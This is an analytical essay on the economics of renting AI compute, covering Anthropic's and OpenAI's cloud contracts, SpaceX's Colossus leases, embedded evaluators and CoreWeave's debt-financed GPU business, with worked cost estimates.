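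OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the total by up to roughly 25%. Anthropic pays for the compute behind the Claude models that cloud companies sell, so Epoch AI counts it in Anthropic's total. That compute makes up perhaps a tenth of the total.

### Growing faster than the world's supply

A developer that uses a small share of the world's AI chips can increase its compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, so they could still increase their share a lot. Developers that own their chips can also grow this way, but renting makes it easier. A tenant can outbid other customers for capacity that several hosts have already built or ordered, while an owner has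 to buy chips and find buildings and power for them.

Suppose two developers together use 20% of a world stock of 16 million H100-equivalents. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*.

| Year | Developers' compute (millions) | World stock (millions) | Share of stock | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 16 | 20% | – |
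| 1 | 12.8 | 48 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 51.2 | 144 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 205 | 432 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 819 | 1,296 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 3,277 | 3,888 | 84% | 95% |

Their share of the chip stock doubles in about two and a half years. In the sixth year they would need more new chips than the whole industry makes, and their share would reach 100% before that year ended. A single developer that started at 10% would take eight years to reach 100%. Four or five developers growing this quickly would together reach it sooner.

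After that, the developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock of it. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Progress could continue even if spending stayed flat, because that spending would still add chips for years and developers can train new models with the compute they have.

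Both companies' plans already imply slower growth in power capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, which means growth of about 3.6-fold, then 1.9-fold, then 1.6-fold. OpenAI forecast internally that it would have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. Computing power will grow faster than power capacity because chips will improve.

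Renting at short notice is also expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

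Even so, Anthropic didn't have enough compute. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's cautious planning is a more likely explanation than renting alone, because OpenAI also rents and its figure was close to Google's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports, without quoting a demand forecast, that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it could still pay its bills if demand was lower than expected.

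### How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. As a result, OpenAI could get large amounts of new capacity only if Microsoft built it or let another company supply it. The companies extended the arrangement in January 2023, when Microsoft made a much larger investment. OpenAI's programming interface, which other businesses use to build on its models, also ran only on Microsoft's cloud.

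By 2024 OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft was providing. The *New York Times* reported that October that some OpenAI staff were complaining about the shortage. Microsoft had agreed in June to let OpenAI use Oracle's data centres as an extension of Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre venture with Oracle, SoftBank and others, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal. OpenAI could now use another host if it first gave Microsoft the chance to supply the capacity. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave in March and a deal with Google later that year.

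Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, in a restructuring that left it with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI also signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Under the latest terms, from April 2026, Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner and keeps a licence to its models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud. Amazon has since begun to offer OpenAI's models. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue from hosting OpenAI's models for customers, but Epoch AI notes that it now pays nothing.

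OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024, when Microsoft still controlled its access to other hosts, and grew by about the same factor in 2025, when OpenAI had more freedom to use them. These figures therefore don't show that exclusivity slowed OpenAI down. But keeping up that rate meant adding 1.3 gigawatts in 2025, compared with 0.4 in 2024, and Microsoft might not have been willing or able to supply that much alone. Microsoft got a very large purchase commitment in exchange for giving up its veto, so OpenAI still depends on it for a great deal of compute.

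### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published much more about its contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires, became public on 26 October, and Anthropic amended it twice in the following weeks. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms for the main suppliers. The table combines these terms with the higher Google minimum from the first amendment and Patience's figures for Lambda and Nscale, two smaller cloud companies.

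| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
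| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | – | Depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | – | Anthropic may cancel, because Lambda missed a lease deadline |

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they count different things. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the lowest total, which is the sum of the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which includes the full value of the SpaceXAI contracts even though either side can end them. It also gives wider totals of at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and up to $750 billion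 with chip leases.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of contracts to an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031. It dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake, because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments, plus $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

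Anthropic left the total for its purchase and lease commitments blank in its October filing. The filing listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases not yet started at the end of June, plus about $245 billion of obligations from later agreements. These add up to $832 billion, close to the roughly $800 billion given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but the categories overlap, so the sum is only a rough guide. Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November.

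Anthropic may never pay all of this. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was in contracts that could be terminated, or that depended on a supplier securing money, buildings or regulatory approval. The remaining $682 billion or so is firmer. Of the later total of $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. About half of the total falls due after 2030.

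Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use of Claude or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out, but Anthropic must keep paying its hosts. An owner of chips also loses money when demand falls, but it can sell the chips or rent them out. Anthropic may be able to sublet its capacity, depending on its contracts.

### The hold-up problem

Once a developer has rewritten its software for one host's chips, the host can demand a higher price when the contract comes up for renewal or when the developer needs something the contract does not cover. Hart and Moore's chef faced the same risk, because the chef's training would have been useful only on the skipper's yacht. A developer that expects the host to raise its price will invest less in adapting to that host. The risk is greater when the host has a competing model, because the host may gain from weakening the developer even if it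 loses some rent.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had acquired equity and rights to a share of revenue. To varying degrees, they had also acquired rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

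The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and could make it costly for the AI developers in them to change hosts. They also thought the cloud companies could learn technical and business secrets that no one else could. The study did not conclude that any company had broken the law, and it predates most of the contracts now in force. For instance, Microsoft has since given up its exclusivity.

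Anthropic similarly warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies", as Forlini reports. All three are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that any host has behaved this way.

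The large contracts leave less room for a hold-up than short leases would. They fix minimum payments for years ahead, and a host that seriously failed to deliver would risk losing a customer worth $45 billion or more. The minimum payments also protect the hosts, which have made specialised investments. Amazon built its New Carlisle site in Indiana for Anthropic, and Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had made no commitment, it could have demanded a discount once the site was finished.

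The SpaceXAI leases give Anthropic much less protection, since SpaceXAI can end them on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfigured software and slower service. Once all the capacity is delivered, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, so moving would cost roughly one to one and a half months' rent. SpaceXAI could therefore raise its price somewhat before it became worthwhile for Anthropic to leave, assuming Anthropic had somewhere else to go.

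Financing also ties Anthropic to its suppliers. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion in stages. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, the credit becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, so a delay could leave Anthropic short of both chips and cash. But a supplier that harmed Anthropic would also reduce the value of its own stake in the company. Anthropic went public in November at a value near $1.5 trillion, so a 10% stake would be worth about $150 billion.

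Anthropic adapted its software to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provided about half of its capacity in 2025, although the theory predicts that a developer in this position will avoid adapting to a competitor's chips. Long contracts and Amazon's shareholding may have reassured Anthropic, or it may have needed chips too urgently to be selective.

Anthropic tries to limit its dependence on any one supplier by using several, with software that can move between them. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spent years building a system that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud. Portable software makes it easier to refuse one host's demands, but only if another host has spare capacity. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, and the replacement capacity it found in the third quarter cost much more. Anthropic would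 also still owe its minimum payments if it moved work elsewhere.

Adding suppliers has also protected Anthropic less than their number suggests. The Lambda and Nscale contracts might have reduced its dependence on the largest companies, but both are now in doubt. Patience argues that using several suppliers protects Anthropic but still gives the hyperscalers, which own most of the capacity, considerable influence over its costs. That description of the market seems right to me, though it applies more to future capacity than to what Anthropic already has under contract.

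### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is now trying to rent in a way that gives its competitors less control. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities that contractors run for it. Partners find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic chooses the chips later, when it knows better what it needs. One of the contractors is Fluidstack, a data-centre company. The first facility opened in 2026. Forlini reports that the chip leases last five years and total $125.2 billion before interest.

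Anthropic still buys very little under this plan. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, less than 0.2% of the value of the leases it had signed but not yet started. Landlords and leasing companies own the assets and can borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Anthropic makes many of the decisions an owner normally would, such as which chips to install, without having to raise the money to buy the assets.

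Anthropic also takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Some power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, so they will outlast several generations of chips. At some sites Anthropic must pay the full cost of fuel for gas-fired generators, with no upper limit. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic could let its five-year chip leases expire but would still have to pay for buildings and electricity.

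Under Anthropic Direct, competitors no longer operate the data centres, but they sometimes remain in the supply chain. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is Anthropic's largest financing partner for infrastructure in 2026, with up to $42 billion. Some cloud companies and chip suppliers have also contributed money or credit guarantees to the expansion. Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute and to replace expensive short-term rentals. That will take time, because nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable contracts is payable after September 2027, months after SpaceXAI will be free to give notice.

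### Evaluators inside the developers

A host can learn little from its usage records about whether a developer's model is dangerous. In late 2026 both developers gave outside evaluators a much closer view. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

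In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, so its access may be narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The developers, not the companies that host them, granted this access. Google could therefore give evaluators the same access to DeepMind without changing who owns its chips. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as suggesting that the company will keep embedded evaluators even if its competitors do not, but wants the whole industry to adopt other measures for slowing development. METR's position is weaker than that of bank examiners, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away, while METR's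 access depends on Anthropic's agreement.

An evaluator could check whether a developer had disclosed all its large training runs by comparing the developer's account with its hosts' bills, if the hosts or the contracts allowed it. Anthropic Direct may weaken that check, because Anthropic's contractors will run the sites instead of large cloud companies with their own records and interests.

More parties have the power to stop the models than have permission to inspect them. Anthropic's managers can halt their own training runs, and a trust that Anthropic created to protect its public mission can elect a majority of the board. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Suppliers that invested in Anthropic mostly hold non-voting shares, so they have more power over it as hosts than as shareholders. Amazon had a part in the June 2026 order that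 took two Claude models offline, but no single host can stop Claude everywhere.

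## Colossus, built for one developer and rented to its rivals

Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its AI model, Grok. In 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which rented the entire original site to Anthropic and then leased other chips to Google. SpaceX now develops frontier AI while leasing computing power to two of its competitors. The leases are very large but easy to end, and Musk has claimed a right to take chips back from any customer whose AI harms humanity.

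### How xAI built so quickly

xAI put Colossus in the shell of an existing factory and had the first cluster running in 122 days. The first cluster of Colossus II, a larger complex in Memphis and nearby Southaven, Mississippi, took 91 days. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. The comparison flatters xAI, because the benchmark is for a whole data centre on undeveloped land and xAI's figures are only for the first cluster at each site. It was still very fast, and by mid-2026 the two sites supplied about one gigawatt of computing capacity.

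The factory lacked enough electricity for an AI cluster, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) reports that the turbines at first ran without pollution controls or Clean Air Act permits, which xAI got away with by classifying them as temporary. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first chips started running. Willison also mentions reports he considers credible that link the site to a rise in hospital admissions, though one site's effect is hard to separate from that of a city's other polluters.

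Because xAI owned the site, it did not have to persuade a landlord to accept the legal risk. But a neocloud could have used the same factory and turbines. xAI saved time mainly by reusing a building and generating power before it had permits, and it could do so on this scale because Musk could raise the money for the chips.

SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. Control hardly changed, because Musk ran both companies, and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82% of its votes after the share sale in June. The takeover brought SpaceX large losses. In 2025 its AI business, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost another $2.5 billion on revenue of $0.8 billion.

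### The leases to Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, the original site, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that the rent was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June. In June, the second amendment to SpaceX's S-1 (*S-1/A#2*) gave a higher figure of about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus II.

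Google's lease followed in early June. Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, with a lower fee while SpaceX installed them. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it was more than a month late, Google could end the lease immediately or take fewer chips for a lower rent. Google called the deal a short-term bridge, according to The Dallas Express.

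The Anthropic lease has since grown a lot. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report citing Reuters, put its maximum value at $84.5 billion in late September. By late October, the maximum had risen to $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with the new ones.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
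|---|---|---|---|
| Full monthly rent | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Full rent starts | July 2026 | December 2026 | October 2026 |
| Lease ends, if nobody cancels | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Either side can first give notice | August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements | after 31 December 2026 |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Musk seemed to contradict the filed terms in late May, when he wrote that the Anthropic lease was for 180 days, with 90 days' notice on either side. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* took this to mean a fixed term of 180 days, after which either side could give notice. SpaceX's first prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), had mentioned the 90 days' notice but no fixed term.

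The June amendment resolves most of the discrepancy. It allowed either side to give 90 days' notice after the first three months, so the lease had to last at least about 180 days. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, dates the signing to 3 May, so the lease could have ended around 1 November 2026. If neither side cancelled, it would run until May 2029. The Next Web put the earliest exit in late January 2027, but the filed terms do not support that date. Anthropic's firm commitment was therefore about six months' rent, or at most $7.5 billion, although press reports valued the deal at nearly $45 billion.

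Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, because SpaceX might need the chips back. The short term also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing them, as companies must do with contracts their business substantially depends on. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would readily take the chips. In the third quarter a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX therefore seems to depend on that customer, unless it could find a replacement as easily as it told the SEC.

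Under the October terms, Anthropic can leave between April and June 2027 at the earliest. 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial report, states that Anthropic executives indicated at a meeting with analysts that they would not continue the contracts beyond mid-2027. If so, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion for the seven months from December to June and would never owe most of the $120.5 billion. Musk responded that he would happily take all the compute back.

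Less than two weeks later, Musk said that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX (IBTimes UK, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, 2026). That would be about ten times what the two Colossus sites supplied in mid-2026. He has also said that Google wants more capacity (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026). Both sides have reason to posture before the notice dates, so these statements are weak evidence about whether the leases will last.

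### What the tenants pay per GPU-hour

A month averages about 730 hours, so the hourly price per GPU is the monthly rent divided by the number of GPUs and then by 730.

| Lease | Calculation | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $920 million ÷ 110,000 ÷ 730 | $11.46 |
| Anthropic, if the rent covered only Colossus 1 | $1.25 billion ÷ 220,000 ÷ 730 | $7.78 |
| Anthropic, with the GPUs in both sites | $1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ÷ 730 | $5.27 |

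The $7.78 figure is an upper limit because it is calculated as if all of Anthropic's rent went toward Colossus 1. The rent also covered roughly 105,000 GPUs in Colossus II, and including them lowers the average to $5.27. All three figures include the processors, storage and networking that SpaceX supplies with the GPUs.

Google's price per GPU is more than twice Anthropic's, but Google is probably getting better chips. Colossus 1 contains several generations of Nvidia hardware, while SpaceX's newer sites use Blackwell, a recent generation. The GB200, a type of Blackwell GPU, has a rated speed about 2.3 times that of an H100. If all the GPUs Google rents are GB200s, it pays about $5 per H100-equivalent per hour, close to what Anthropic paid per GPU for a mixture of older and newer chips. Rental prices generally vary with chip age and contract length, and both of these contracts commit the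 tenant for only a few months.

The price of Anthropic's later capacity is harder to work out. The new rent of $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs at the average price in the June terms, but only about 370,000 at Google's price.

### Did the leases move chips to faster developers?

In May 2026 SpaceX had more computing capacity than Grok needed, and Anthropic had too little for its customers. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). SpaceX referred to "unused compute capacity" in its first prospectus (The Deep Dive, *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*).

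SpaceX could spare Colossus 1 partly because demand for Grok was weak and partly because the site had technical problems. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away and found the delays too long. The network was ageing, and the mix of chips made matters worse. These problems harm training more than inference, because training depends on fast links between chips. Anthropic uses the capacity mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive, so the lease put the chips to fuller use and on work that suits them better.

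Anthropic soon raised the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and on its Opus models for business customers, citing the SpaceX deal. If each of the 325,000 GPUs was at least as powerful as an H100, they added at least 27% to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic could not have built its own site in the few months it took to gain this capacity.

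It is harder to tell how much Grok lost. Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus II, and SpaceX told investors it had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants. But Anthropic rented chips in Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, and SpaceX could have used those chips for that training. The night before Anthropic's announcement, xAI gave customers less than two weeks' notice that it was withdrawing several Grok models. Willison wondered whether those models had been running on Colossus 1, which would mean the site was less idle than SpaceX suggested.

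The Google lease probably didn't reassign any chips that SpaceX was already using. Cape Fear Advisors argues that SpaceX had not yet installed the 110,000 GPUs when it signed, since otherwise it would have charged the full $920 million a month from the start. Waiting three months cost it about $2.76 billion in rent. If so, SpaceX promised Google chips that it might otherwise have bought for Grok, or might not have bought at all.

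The rent has transformed SpaceX's finances. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than it earned from its Starlink satellite internet service. Some of that came from Grok and from Cursor, a programming company SpaceX had bought. But if Bloomberg identified the largest customer correctly, Anthropic paid about $5.0 billion, or two-thirds of the total. In May, Chkaiban had expected the Anthropic deal to bring in only $3–4 billion a year.

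SpaceX can spend this money on more chips, and Musk planned to have over a million GPUs running at Colossus II by the end of 2026. The leases at first gave more compute to developers that already had more than SpaceXAI, but they could eventually help SpaceXAI catch up if it keeps enough of the new chips for Grok. An owner can decide again whether to rent out its chips or use them each time a lease ends, and SpaceX told investors that the option to use the chips itself was one advantage of the arrangement.

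### The claim to "reclaim the compute"

After Anthropic announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg notes that this right was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract included it. In its prospectus, SpaceX describes the rent, term and notice period of the Anthropic agreements, and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, but does not mention this right.

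Because the contracts are private, such a clause could still exist. Cloud companies commonly forbid certain uses of their machines and may suspend customers who break the rules. They seldom describe these routine terms to investors. But a right to immediately cut off a tenant paying over a billion dollars a month would have been important to SpaceX's investors, and SpaceX did tell them about the 90-day notice. Musk was more likely describing how he might use SpaceX's ordinary rights than quoting from a contract.

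Musk did not say who would judge whether an AI had harmed humanity. Willison presumed it would be Musk himself, who has the power to decide for SpaceX as its chief executive and controlling shareholder. If a contract does contain the clause, a court or arbitrator might later rule that SpaceX had misused it, but the tenant could lose access to the chips in the meantime. Musk would also have a conflict of interest, because he would be judging a competitor of Grok.

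His opinion of Anthropic has already changed quickly. Three months before the lease he called the company "evil", but he approved the deal after spending time with its senior staff and asking how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance of the deal lasting two years at 80%, and thought the person in charge mattered more than the wording of the provision.

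Those conversations were an informal kind of inspection, and they took place before the lease began. A host's usage records show little about how a model behaves, so Musk would probably have to judge harm from public reports or what Anthropic chose to tell him.

Either side can end a lease with 90 days' notice and no reason, but the tenant keeps the chips for those three months. A harm clause would presumably let SpaceX act at once, but only if it could show harm. SpaceX cannot give notice yet, because neither tenant's lease allows it before 2027. If Musk decided in December 2026 that Claude was harming humanity, SpaceX would need a harm clause, a breach of contract by Anthropic or an order from a court or government to disconnect it lawfully. SpaceX's engineers could cut the connection without any of these, but SpaceX might then have to pay damages.

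Anthropic would lose a lot of capacity but keep its models, since it owns the weights and has other hosts. About half of its compute spending in the third quarter went to SpaceX, if Bloomberg is right about the customer. The share of its capacity at risk is smaller than that, because short-term compute costs more. Anthropic would probably have to tighten its usage limits again while it looked for replacements in a market with few spare chips. Google would lose far less, because it owns most of the chips it uses.

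Three months' notice would give either tenant time to move its work, and Musk has promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". An immediate cut-off would be much more disruptive and could end a training run on SpaceX's chips, though Anthropic could keep running any finished model that it also ran elsewhere.

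## CoreWeave and the market for rented GPUs

CoreWeave, an American neocloud, buys chips to rent them out. Unlike SpaceX, which could use the chips it rents out to train Grok, CoreWeave has no frontier model, so its customers need not worry that it will favour a laboratory of its own. But they do depend on its ability to borrow, because it expected to earn about $13 billion in 2026 and spend almost three times that on chips and data centres. Its long contracts with large customers make the borrowing possible, but they leave little capacity for anyone else.

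### From contract to data centre

CoreWeave usually finds a customer before it adds capacity. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said a typical contract lasts five years. The large contracts are take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it.

CoreWeave then borrows against the contract. According to CoreWeave's first-quarter filing, one of its subsidiaries arranged a loan of up to $8.5 billion in March 2026. The subsidiary can draw the money in stages until June 2027 and must repay it by March 2032. The amount it can draw depends on the cost of the equipment and on how far the expected income exceeds the repayments. The lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly all its assets, but with few exceptions they cannot pursue the parent company for repayment. Lenders have become more comfortable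 with such loans. CoreWeave pays an effective interest rate of 15% on its oldest one and 7% on the March loan.

CoreWeave uses the money to buy GPUs and puts them in data centres that it leases, usually for five to fifteen years. Once the cluster is running, the customer's payments cover the interest and repayments, and CoreWeave keeps what is left. It expects to repay the loan by the time the contract ends, and can then rent out the chips again. Agrawal gave the example of the A100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. CoreWeave recently signed a rental contract for A100s that runs into 2029.

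CoreWeave's building leases last longer, on average, than its contracts with customers. At the end of March 2026 it expected to collect all of its $98.8 billion of contracted revenue within seven years, but its data-centre and office leases had an average of eleven years left. It had also agreed to rent a 525-megawatt site for sixteen years, for about $19 billion. If demand for AI compute falls and customers don't renew their contracts, CoreWeave will still owe rent on the buildings.

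A delay at any step holds up the customer. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside developer finished a data centre late, which postponed a delivery and reduced CoreWeave's spending that year. Two other neoclouds that signed contracts with Anthropic have had trouble earlier in the process, Lambda with a lease and Nscale with its financing. CoreWeave is much larger than either. It told investors that it added nearly 500 megawatts of power capacity in the second quarter of 2026, more than the total capacity of any other neocloud.

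### CoreWeave's growth and debt

The table shows how quickly CoreWeave grew in 2026. The second-quarter figures come from CoreWeave (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.08 billion | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating result | –$0.14 billion | –$0.05 billion | $0.21 billion |
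| Net interest cost | $0.54 billion | $0.64 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Net loss | $0.74 billion | $0.63 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Contracted future revenue, end of quarter | $98.8 billion | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |
| Debt, end of quarter | $24.9 billion | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion |

The first figure for contracted revenue excludes some expected income that the later two include. CoreWeave now makes an operating profit, but its interest costs are four times that profit. Its debt grew by 88% in six months. This growth is less alarming than it looks if customers honour their contracts, because the contracted revenue is nearly three times the debt. However, CoreWeave must also pay for electricity, rent and staff out of that revenue.

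CoreWeave depends on very few customers to honour their contracts. Two customers, which the filing does not name, provided 45% and 20% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. A year earlier, a single customer provided 72%. Future revenue is spread more widely, and CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the largest customer's share of the backlog at no more than 35%, down from 85% at the start of 2025.

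### What 1,000 GPUs cost for a month

Rents for H100s fell far below their 2023 peak as supply grew, and some investors concluded that old chips would soon be worth little. But in July 2026 CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its products because demand exceeded supply, customers were earning more from inference, and components had become more expensive.

On CoreWeave's August call, Michael Intrator, the chief executive, said the prices of older chips were at or above their level of years ago, while Agrawal said they were similar to or higher than a year earlier. Agrawal's comparison is less impressive because rents had already fallen by that earlier date. Both men were speaking to investors who worried about the value of the company's chips.

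CoreWeave does not publish an average price, but we can estimate one roughly from its accounts. Its second-quarter revenue was $2.58 billion from about one gigawatt of active power, not counting capacity it switched on during the quarter. That is $1.18 an hour for each kilowatt. The Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe needs about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100, including supporting equipment, so CoreWeave's revenue was about $1.50 an hour for each H100's worth of power. Most of that revenue came from contracts that large customers had signed before the July increase, so a small developer will probably pay more.

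In a month, 1,000 GPUs running continuously use about 730,000 GPU-hours.

| Basis of the price | Price per GPU-hour | 1,000 GPUs for a month |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's average, as estimated above | $1.50 | $1.1 million |
| Illustrative price for a smaller customer | $3.00 | $2.2 million |
| Anthropic's June terms with SpaceX | $5.27 | $3.8 million |

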